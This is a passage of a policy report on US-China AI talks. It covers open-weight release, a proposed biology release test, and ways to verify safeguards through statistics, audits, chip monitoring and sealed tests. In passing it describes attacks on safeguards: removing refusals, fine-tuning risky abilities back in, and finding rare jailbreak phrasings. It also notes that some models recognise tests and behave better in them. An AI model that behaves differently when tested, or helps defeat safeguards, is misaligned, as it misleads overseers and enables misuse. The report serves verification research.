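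Filtering would probably not work as well for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suppresses precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, better than it suppresses general tendencies. Finding a software flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it, and that skill comes from ordinary programming. Even in biology, an attacker can sometimes put back what the developer left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which further training on viral genomes restored some risky abilities to Evo 2, a biological model whose developers had excluded such genomes from its training data.

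### The case for keeping models open

Open models help defenders as well as attackers, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July attack. Research on tampering also depends on open models, since outsiders can't directly examine or modify a model that stays on a company's computers.

Openly released models matter most to countries that cannot afford to train frontier models. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's largest, Rakuten AI 3.0, turned out to be a version of DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Indian companies that use Chinese models face uncertainty about future releases if Beijing restricts them (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Replacing them with a hosted American model also carries some risk,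 since Washington's June order cut off every customer of Anthropic's best models overnight. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever either government does.

American businesses would also lose something if open releases were restricted. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also praised open models for their "geostrategic value" and promised them a supportive environment.

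Most of these benefits come from models that are not especially dangerous. A customer service assistant, for example, does not need to be able to design a pathogen. The benefits are therefore a strong argument against a general ban on open release, but a much weaker one against holding back the few models that fail a serious safety test. Cyber defenders have the best claim to an exception, because they may need models that can hack as well as the attackers' can.

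### Whether the talks should cover open release

MacCarthy and Schonander would put the security of open models on the agenda as a technical problem that neither country has solved. They would not ask China to publish fewer open models. Nearly all Chinese models are open, and Chinese companies have used openness to get their products into the world's software, so such a request would add to Beijing's suspicion that the US is trying to contain China. Washington would also be in an awkward position if it asked for restrictions abroad on something it promotes at home. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a deal that would give China better chips in return for restraining its open models.

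Critics of Beijing count the spread of open-weight models among their main complaints, according to Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. To these critics, talks about exported risk would cover very little if they left out open release, which is how most Chinese models reach foreigners. Chinese laboratories supply nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, a more specific claim than Bessent's about the French refrigerators. But DeepSeek also runs a hosted service, so CrowdStrike's claim alone does not show that the hackers used a downloaded copy.

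The critics are right that open models have to be on the agenda. An exchange about testing that covered only hosted models would leave out the models that developers cannot correct after release. But MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about how to raise the subject. A question such as "How do you test an altered version before you publish?" applies to OpenAI's open models as much as to DeepSeek's, and Chinese experts could answer it without conceding that openness is a mistake. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask companies and researchers what early warning signs they see in the latest open models, which would give its delegates something concrete to bring.

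### Certification through the companies that distribute models

MacCarthy proposes a stricter rule for the American market in his own article, published the same day as the one with Schonander. A neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test models against these standards before release and certify those that passed. Cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to check that a foreign open model had a certificate before hosting it. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

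The advantage of regulating distributors such as Hugging Face is that Washington has authority over them even when it has none over the developer. But a criminal could download an uncertified model from a site in another country. Hugging Face could also easily recognise an exact copy of a rejected file, but it would have much more trouble recognising one that someone had trained further and renamed, and users publish such variants all the time.

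Certification would work mainly through its effect on developers. A Chinese company that wanted American business customers would have a commercial reason to test its model, and to leave out dangerous material, before publishing it anywhere. It would lose that reason if it did not care about American customers, or if it expected auditors to fail Chinese models whatever precautions it took. Beijing would have grounds to suspect such bias, since some in Washington already want to ban Chinese models. The standards would therefore have to apply to American open models too, and Chinese developers would need some way to appeal.

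### China's draft controls on model weights

Beijing has gone further than Washington toward controlling open release, though it was still sending mixed signals in July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 16 July, and that the next day Xi urged his audience in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source. Meanwhile, Reuters had learned that the Ministry of Commerce had met with leading developers about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones.

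On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. A company would need a licence to export the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. The draft would ban the export of some technologies, including AI that writes malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure. Customers abroad could still use a restricted model as a hosted service, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

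China's draft export controls would restrict open release only mildly. They exempt technology that is already public and offer automatic licences for publishing restricted models, a procedure that Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes as "immediate approval upon filing". Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, while the rest of the draft awaits a final decision. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal.

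The licence rule for weights also does little for safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) places it among the controls that mainly protect Chinese intellectual property. The rule depends on a model's size and ranking, which partly indicate its abilities but not its safeguards, so a careless developer would get the same automatic licence as a careful one. ChinaTalk adds that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, or to build them just under 2 trillion parameters.

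Even so, the draft changes what the two governments can discuss. It gives Chinese officials a legal checkpoint before the weights leave the company. The ministry also justified the ban on malicious code tools partly by the danger that non-state actors might obtain them, and Bessent described his protocol in almost the same terms in May. American delegates could therefore ask how China would apply its own rule, which is easier for Beijing to accept than a foreign demand for a new one. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

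The United States has no comparable rule. Most of the measures under discussion there would stop Americans from using Chinese models but would not stop anyone from publishing them. The FRONTIER Act would be an exception, but Congress has not passed it.

### A release test both countries could apply

A rule for open models needs a test, a threshold, someone to run the test, and a consequence for crossing the threshold. Suppose the two governments wrote such a rule for biology, where the harm would be most serious and their interests align most. The figures below are hypothetical unless a source is named.

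The rule would cover any model that its developer wanted to publish and had trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and China's draft would be too high. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.

Ideally the testers would watch novices use the model in a laboratory. But reliably detecting a rise in their success rate from 5 to 10 percent would take about 870 people, far too many for every release. The testers would instead give the model 400 difficult questions about harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. Trained biologists score 50 percent on average, and that is the threshold. With 400 questions a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of

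1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. The rule therefore treats close results separately.

| Highest score of any version tested | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 45 percent | The developer may publish the weights |
| 45 to 55 percent | The testers repeat the test with more questions and apply the 50 percent threshold |
| Above 55 percent | The developer may not publish the weights |

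The testers would try the model in four ways: as the developer built it, with its refusals removed, after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and with scientific papers to consult. Only the highest score would count. CAISI would run the test in the United States, and a laboratory chosen by the Cyberspace Administration would run it in China. Each would write its own questions to a shared specification, so neither would have to show the other its most sensitive material. To check that the two sets of questions were equally hard, both laboratories would test the same public model. If its two scores differed by more than about 7 points, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the laboratories would have to adjust their questions.

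Suppose a company in Hangzhou submits a model that scores 30 percent as built, because it refuses many of the questions, and 58 percent after testers remove the refusals. It fails, but the company may still offer it as a hosted model with monitoring. The company may also train a new version without the dangerous material and submit that. If the new version scores 41 percent or less, the company can publish it, and users abroad get a model that is nearly as good for everything else.

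China could enforce this by granting its automatic licence only to models that had passed. The United States would need either a new law, which might face a challenge on free-speech grounds, or a promise from the companies that signed the September accord. A promise would be easier to get than a law, but companies could break it more easily.

The test would hold back some models that are harmless in practice, because good answers do not guarantee success in the laboratory. It would also pass some models that become dangerous later, when someone finds a better way to train them or connects them to better tools. Neither government could do anything about copies already released, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat lower than the evidence requires.

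Chinese companies would also bear more of the burden, because they publish their best models while most leading American companies do not. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a requirement that American developers watch for misuse of any hosted model that would fail the same test and protect its weights from theft, since a stolen model could pose the same dangers as a published one.

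## How one government could check the other's safeguards

If CAISI ran a biology test on American models and a Chinese laboratory ran one on Chinese models, each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other's results. Suppose a Chinese official tells an American delegation that Chinese companies make sure their models won't help anyone build a biological weapon. The Americans would need to check whether a rule requires this, whether companies follow the rule, and whether following it reduces the risk.

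Any of these can be true while the others are false. Chinese companies could comply fully with their registration rules without doing much about pathogens, because the required tests mainly cover other things. An American company may run an excellent filter that no law requires, and drop it next year. Government investigators got four leading American models to plan terrorist attacks, even though all four had safeguards.

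| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | The text of the law, instructions to companies, a record of penalties | Mostly the public |
| Companies follow it | Test reports, computer logs, statements by staff, inspections | The companies and their regulator |
| It reduces the risk | Tests of the model with and without the safeguard, by people trying to defeat it | Anyone who can use the model as an attacker would |

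A government could easily mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the US think tank RAND, points out that a government might confirm beyond doubt that a model scored below some limit on a test. The government would still need a separate analysis to find out whether a low score means a low risk.

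### What an outsider can check without permission

Published law is the easiest thing to check. Chinese officials can read California's SB 53, including its maximum fine, and American officials can read China's measures on generative AI. But Chinese officials cannot read the White House's testing framework, so they have to rely on what the US government says it covers.

A record of penalties is harder to interpret. If California fined no one under SB 53 for two years, the companies might have obeyed the law, or the state might not have checked. Regulators could help by publishing how many reports they reviewed and how many companies they required to make changes. A Chinese regulator that had rejected 40 of 500 models for failing a weapons test would be more convincing than one that had rejected none.

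An outsider can check an open-weight model by running it. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's help to test R1-0528, and anyone who doubts the result can download the model and repeat the tests. Testers can also remove the model's refusals and train it further, as an attacker might. They learn a good deal about the model's risks this way, but little about what the developer did before releasing it. MacCarthy describes China as moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. Such a requirement would end this kind of check for the models that most worry Washington, although the October draft export rules stop well short of imposing one.

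With a hosted model, an outsider can only send requests and read the answers. A tester who sends 300 requests for help with pathogens looks much like a criminal, and a careful provider would close the account. The tester would then know that the provider monitors its users, but not how the model would have answered a more patient user. If the provider agrees to leave the account open, the tester can study the model's refusals but can no longer test the monitoring. Chinese testers have another difficulty because, according to MacCarthy, their government has not approved any American model for use in China.

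Baker and colleagues list other limits on testing products from outside. Testers cannot detect a model that a company uses only internally. A dishonest provider might also recognise the testers and treat them differently, though Baker and colleagues think this may be hard. And when a model gives dangerous help, testers cannot tell whether its developer wrote poor safeguards or someone trained good ones away.

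An outsider can check almost nothing about training, internal use or security without help from the company, its staff or a spy. This gap is serious because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a foreign government could have tested every OpenAI product on sale without examining it.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester sends a hosted model a series of dangerous requests, an expert judges each answer, and none of the answers would help an attacker. How safe is the model? If it gives dangerous help in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

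(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in 1 percent of trials, a tester who runs 100 trials will see no failures 37 percent of the time. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the tester needs 299 trials, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. After 299 trials without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, meaning that a model with a rate of 1 percent or more would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

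| Rate the tester wants to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

If no trial produces a dangerous answer, the number of trials needed to rule out a given rate of such answers is roughly three divided by that rate. To rule out a rate of 1 percent, the tester needs 299 trials, or 473 if one of them produces a dangerous answer.

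Testing for several dangers also adds work. To be 95 percent confident about ten kinds of request at once, from nerve agents to attacks on power grids, a tester could allow each test only a 0.5 percent chance of missing a bad model. That takes 528 trials without a failure for each kind, or 5,280 in all, and an expert has to judge every answer.

Even a rate below 1 percent may be too high for a popular service. At 0.9 percent, 10,000 malicious requests a month would produce about 90 dangerous answers. The tester could rule out lower rates with more trials, but ruling out a rate of one dangerous answer per million requests would take about three million trials.

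### Why a clean test may not apply to real use

The calculation assumes that the tester examined the same system that people use. A provider can change a hosted model, its instructions or its filters at any time, so a result from March may not apply to the service in April. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from MIRI, lists ensuring that testers have the right model among the main difficulties in evaluating another country's AI. Open-weight models avoid this problem at first, because testers can compare their copy with the published file, but users soon alter their own copies.

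A model may also behave better in tests than in use, even if nobody at the company intends it to. Some recent models show signs of recognising that they are being tested. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) concludes that researchers lack methods that stay reliable with such models. Scher, who also helped write the survey and MIRI's draft treaty, would therefore treat a test score as a reason to investigate further, and never as definitive evidence.

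Attackers are a bigger problem for the arithmetic because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose that one phrasing in a thousand reliably gets past a model's refusals. A tester who drew 299 phrasings at random would have about a 74 percent chance of missing it and reporting a clean result. An attacker who found that phrasing once could share it with others and keep using it, succeeding 100 percent of the time rather than 0.1 percent. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still fairly easy to craft requests that got around developers' restrictions.

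The trials may not be independent either. Three hundred versions of one question mostly test the model's response to that question. For these reasons, a government should put more weight on a report from a skilled team that spent two months trying to defeat the safeguards than on a long run of ordinary questions. But the team's report has no simple margin of error, and its value depends on how good the team was.

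Outside testing can expose a bad safeguard much more reliably than it can certify a good one. If American testers found a request that made a Chinese model give usable instructions for a nerve agent, they could show the request to Chinese officials, who could try it themselves, so neither side would have to trust the other.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and inspectors

A government needs information from inside companies to find out whether they follow a rule. Scher proposes stationing full-time auditors in the organisations most likely to break an agreement, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for the US government and inspect plants in their own country. The auditors that American companies promised to hire under the September accord will work for the companies, so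 Beijing would see only what the companies or the White House chose to release.

A foreign government would trust auditors more if it had helped choose them, but the company's own government would trust them less. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third party could reassure the country under inspection that the inspectors were not there to steal secrets, though such a body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, they mention a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The long dispute over American inspections of Chinese companies' financial auditors suggests that even access to paperwork can be hard to negotiate.

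Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. Scher proposes as a model a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Developing frontier AI takes many people, which makes it more likely that someone will report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there would be a 94 percent chance of at least one report. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 percent. The chances are not actually independent, because a threat from an employer or a government can silence everyone at once. The number of people who know may also shrink as AI does more of the development work.

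Neither government could easily use whistleblowers in the other country. California protects employees who report a danger to state or federal authorities, but not those who report it to Beijing. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which Chinese officials would very likely regard as a scheme to recruit spies. It seems more realistic for each government to protect informants at home and tell the other what it has done about their reports. Each would again be relying on the other's honesty, though a little less than before, because a regulator finds it harder to claim ignorance when a complaint is on record.

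Some cheaper measures would suit companies that generally obey the law. Scher describes having at least five employees from different divisions certify in writing that their company has complied. The precedent is an American law that makes chief executives personally certify financial reports, with criminal penalties for lying. For safeguards, employees might certify that the company finished its tests before release and never switched off its monitoring. Scher thinks such statements would fail against a highly competent adversary, but most careless companies are not highly competent adversaries. Companies could also keep records of their work and hand over selected ones on request, which he considers easier to accept than resident auditors but weaker as evidence.

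Inspections can range from a scheduled visit to a search without warning. Scher and Thiergart think foreign inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately, to count the chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. They argue more broadly that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power. The possibility of an inspection may discourage cheating, but governments may also be reluctant to make such an open accusation.

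Inspectors who found a violation would still have to decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that the government of the country where it happened should normally learn of it before a foreign inspector does. If that government reports the violation, it is probably not behind it, while silence may mean that it is. This is a sensible starting point, but a government may stay silent only because a company has told it nothing, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare break-in suggests.

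### Monitoring chips and data centres

The most ambitious proposals would record what AI chips do. Baker and colleagues combine this approach with human sources in six "layers", each of which could eventually check compliance by itself. They based the scheme on published research and 18 expert interviews, and their paper had not been peer reviewed when they released it.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
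|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Attached devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with what the company declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | Important technical problems remain unsolved |
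| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Each country's agencies look for violations | Already possible, but hard to share as proof |

Whichever layers the governments used, they would have to check that the company had described its use of the chips accurately, that this use obeyed the rules, that no undeclared work was happening in known data centres, and that there were no hidden data centres. The system would be about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a false description but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, a government determined to cheat would build a hidden data centre and have about a 30 percent chance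 of being caught.

Several layers of verification would be more reliable than one. Three layers that each had a 50 percent chance of catching the same violation would together catch it 87.5 percent of the time if they worked independently. They might also reinforce each other, because tampering with chips takes people, any of whom might reveal it.

The technical layers are expensive. Security features in chips would give the clearest view, but chip designers have tended to put speed first, and individual researchers on small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under a US-China agreement, each government would also have to trust security features designed by the other's companies.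 Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because engineers can attach them to existing chips, but a precise check might require millions of them.

Progress on these methods has been slow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. One of the more promising was a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years. Nineteen months later, Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that needed significant research. Limited funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for that kind of device in 2024, and expected between $2 million and $10 million more for related hardware the next year.

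Checks on a chip's location are closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known places. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. The method can detect a violation but not stop it, so officials would have to follow up on suspicious results. The paper proposes developing such tools for export controls now and using them for international agreements later. That might save time, but Beijing would first encounter the technology as a way to deny it chips, and might not later accept it as neutral.

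### Why a check on computing power is not a check on safeguards

Most of these studies are about limits on training or research, with little directly about safeguards. Scher's 28 methods are for enforcing a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Scher and Thiergart would prefer that governments approve a detailed argument that each system is safe, but they considered the science too immature for that and studied limits on computing power as a substitute.

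Inspectors could verify a limit on training compute without learning whether a company's safeguards work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 allow about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. That is less than a third of the 10²⁴ at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit a training run, so the inspectors could rule out a prohibited run within that month's unexplained hours. They would still not know whether the company had tested its models for help with pathogens, or whether its filters worked.

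Safeguards can also fail on a scale too small for such a system to detect. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous at a smaller scale. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing an ordinary research task. A criminal with a downloaded model would need far fewer than thousands of chips.

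Even so, Baker and colleagues think their methods could help enforce some rules on safeguards. A rule could require a company to filter certain requests or to have a second program check the model's answers, and inspectors could check the company's data for either safeguard. According to Scher, many companies already screen requests for prohibited uses, and adding another category would be fairly easy. Proving to an outsider that the screening covers everything would be much harder.

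Sampling could help with part of that proof. Suppose a provider logs every request along with the filter's decision. If an auditor picks 299 logged requests at random and finds that the filter examined all of them, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the logged requests skipped the filter. This calculation suits an audit of logs better than a test of refusals, because an attacker would not choose requests at random. The auditor would also need to know that the log was complete. Chip monitoring would help here, since the logged work should account for the time the chips spent running the model. Finding out whether the filter makes good decisions would still require someone to try to get dangerous requests past it.

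### The conflict between transparency and secrecy

Companies and governments often have good reason to hide the information that would best prove a safeguard works. An inspector with full access to a model could steal it. A list of the requests that defeat a model's safeguards would help its developer repair them, but would also help anyone who wanted to use the model in an attack. Logs contain users' private conversations, and in China an inspector who reads them for signs of weapons research could also find dissidents. Scher warns that governments could misuse several of his methods for repression or surveillance.

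The testers would also have secrets to protect. If the Americans showed a Chinese developer their biology questions in advance, the developer could prepare its model for those questions and leave the rest of the model's knowledge untouched. The questions might also reveal which steps in making a weapon American experts consider hardest. But the developer would want to see the questions before running them, to make sure they did not extract anything beyond a test result.

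One government could check the other's safeguards through a sealed test. The two sides first agree on a program and inspect its code. The developer supplies the model and the testers supply their questions, both encrypted. Protected hardware runs the program without showing either side the other's material. It releases only a short result, perhaps "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature confirming which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues doubt that present hardware would withstand a determined state. The two sides could instead use a small computing centre that they guard together, where the testers control the machines and the developer controls everything that leaves the building.

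A sealed test protects secrets but also hides much of what the two governments hope to learn. An American official who saw only "pass" could not tell whether the model had refused every question or barely met the standard, and would learn nothing about better ways to test. Human auditors could follow up on odd results, but they would remember any secrets they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the audits and then have their memories erased, though it isn't clear when such systems will be reliable enough.

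Governments also have to decide how much to publish about the checks. If both sides can study a method, they can find its flaws and trust it more, but a government that wants to cheat can study it too. Baker and colleagues would probably publish some methods and keep others secret. The same conflict affects even the modest incident channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

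### What talks can establish without proof

Sheehan does not think the two governments have to solve these problems before they talk. He expects detailed questions to show whether officials have worked seriously on a risk, and calls what the Americans would learn "a meaningful source of data", though not a guarantee.

A hypothetical example shows how much American officials could learn from asking China's regulator technical questions. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the regulator really tests models for help with pathogens. They expect a regulator that does this testing to answer well 90 percent of the time, and one that doesn't to answer well 30 percent of the time. Good answers would raise the chance that the testing is real to 75 percent, and poor ones would lower it to 12.5 percent. The officials would learn a lot either way, but if they concluded from good answers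 that the testing was real, they would still have a one in four chance of being wrong.

In talks, officials can explain an unpublished rule or say how they apply a vague one, and experts can judge whether a test is well designed. Talks are least informative about whether companies comply, because an official may describe how the system should work and may not know what happens inside a company. McGuire, who wants much more than talks, told a panel that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the new dialogue is partly meant to prevent misunderstandings, another aim that does not require proof.

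Whether a 75 percent chance is good enough depends on what a government would lose if it were wrong. If the two sides only compare testing methods, a false statement would waste some of the Americans' time and perhaps lead them to adopt a bad idea. If each side promised to test open-weight models before release, a broken promise could do more harm, but each could download the other's models and look for failures. A mutual limit on training would need much stronger proof of compliance, because a country that secretly ignored it might gain a decisive lead. The equipment for checking such a limit is not ready.

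## What earlier agreements about private companies and crisis contact achieved

If the two governments make promises about their AI companies before they can properly verify compliance, their record on earlier promises is the best guide to whether the new ones will last. Since 2015 they have made agreements that depended on the conduct of hackers for hire, chemical makers and audit firms. They have also set up emergency channels, but in 2023 one side refused to answer.

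### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

Presidents Xi and Obama made two promises about hacking during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits both governments not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. It also commits them to cooperate, as far as their own laws allow, with requests to investigate and reduce malicious cyber activity "emanating from their territory". The second promise is closer to exported risk, because it covers hackers whom no government directs. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a summary for Congress by Rennack and Theohary, reports that the White House published the same commitments.

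The first promise required Beijing to restrain its soldiers, intelligence officers and their contractors, and the second required its police to act against private hackers when Washington asked. Outsiders often could not tell these groups apart. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by an American security company, describes a mixture of officials, contractors, "patriotic hackers" and criminals, and says the state probably did not direct them all to the same degree.

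Neither side gained a right to inspect anything. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests, and the two governments would use a hotline for disputes over those requests. In practice, the main evidence on the first promise came from companies like FireEye, which could count break-ins on their customers' networks.

Counts of break-ins by suspected Chinese groups fell steeply. FireEye identified 262 break-ins by 72 such groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 that affected American organisations. Intruders often stay in a network for months, so FireEye also counted how many break-ins were active at one time. Lawfare reads FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 active break-ins in a typical month of 2014 and fewer than 10 from the autumn of 2015. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)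 reported a 90 percent fall over two years and said China appeared to be keeping its word.

However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the army, the public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial spying in May 2014, and by the summer of 2015 it was preparing sanctions. According to *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai's 2018 brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing sent one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials to negotiate before the sanctions could spoil Xi's visit. The threat of sanctions therefore explains the pledge well, and may explain some of the decline before it.

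Better concealment may also explain some of the fall, since Beijing was moving the work from the army to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security. Suppose FireEye detected 60 percent of break-ins in 2014 and 20 percent in 2016. The drop from 65 detected break-ins to 8 would then mean that actual break-ins fell from about 108 to 40, or by 63 percent instead of 88. Concealment could explain the whole drop only if the detection rate had fallen to about 7 percent. A real decline seems likely, though it was probably smaller than the one reported in headlines.

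According to American prosecutors, the thefts continued. In November 2017 the Justice Department announced charges against three hackers from Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou. They had allegedly stolen trade secrets from one victim between December 2015 and March 2016, within about six months of the pledge. In October 2017 American officials had used the agreed dialogue to ask China to investigate Boyusec and stop it. "We received no meaningful response," a spokesperson said, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*.

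The charges did not accuse the Chinese government, though security researchers linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security. If the charges were true and the researchers were right, Beijing had broken its first promise. If the hackers were working for themselves, Beijing had failed to act on a request about private hackers on its territory, and its second promise covered such requests.

A year later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made, Reuters reported. In December 2018 the Justice Department said the hacking alleged in a further indictment violated the 2015 commitment.

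Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the relapse. Beijing may never have intended to stop, only to avoid getting caught. Or it may have kept the pledge while good relations were worth something, and lost interest once Washington was imposing tariffs and blocking Chinese investment anyway. Public evidence does not settle which is right. If Beijing never intended to stop, better detection would help an AI agreement most. If it lost interest as relations worsened, the agreement would also need to offer China something that a trade war could not take away.

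Kimmel compares the pledge with AI talks and calls it short-lived and unenforceable. Kimmel blames the pledge's wording, because neither government trusts the other to judge "intent". An AI agreement that named specific events would avoid this problem, because it would cover those events regardless of intent.

### Chinese controls on fentanyl and its ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has caused most American overdose deaths in recent years. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), testimony to a House committee, describes Chinese companies as an important source of the chemicals that Mexican cartels use to make the drug. The US State Department has said it has no evidence that Beijing deliberately directs shipments. Legitimate businesses and a few criminal ones sell the same goods, and most of the victims are abroad. The fentanyl trade therefore resembles exported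 risk more closely than hacking by spies does, though Liu's testimony is about drugs and the comparison with AI is an inference.

China has repeatedly promised to control the trade and suspended its help. The table draws on Liu, Kimmel and Manufacturing Business Technology's *China Announces Restrictions on Chemicals After Deal with Trump on Fentanyl Tariffs*.

| Date | What China did | What was happening between the governments |
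|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class | Trump had asked for it |
| 2020 to 2022 | Stalled cooperation, then formally suspended it | Disputes over human rights and Taiwan |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Warned exporters, joined a working group, controlled seven more substances | Biden and Xi had met in California |
| Early 2025 | Paused cooperation | New US tariffs |
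| July 2025 | Controlled two more ingredients | Tariffs still in force |
| November 2025 | Required licences to export 13 chemicals to the US, Canada and Mexico | Washington halved its fentanyl tariff |
| May 2026 | Added three chemicals to the licence list | Trump and Xi had just met in Beijing |

The broadest promise came in autumn 2025, when China agreed to "halt the flow" of fentanyl ingredients into the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States in return cut its extra tariff on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 percent, and it said its officials would monitor compliance, as Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs order to lower fentanyl-related tariffs targeting China* (2025) reported.

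To carry this out, drug regulators must list a chemical, customs officers must stop unlicensed exports, and local police must pursue companies that cheat. Only the listing is easy to see from Washington. China says it had removed more than 140,000 illegal advertisements by June 2024 and has exchanged information with the United States more than a hundred times since 2024. Nobody has independently verified these figures. Liu would judge the controls by refused licences, seizures, prosecutions, closed firms and blocked payments, and finds limited public evidence of any sustained effort.

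The one good example of enforcement came in November 2024, when the United States charged Hubei Aoks and several of its employees, and China's Ministry of Public Security reported that it had made arrests and dissolved the company. Liu rightly warns against generalising from this case, but it contrasts with the silence over Boyusec. Chinese police can act against a private company at American request when relations are good enough and, perhaps, when the company is of no use to the state.

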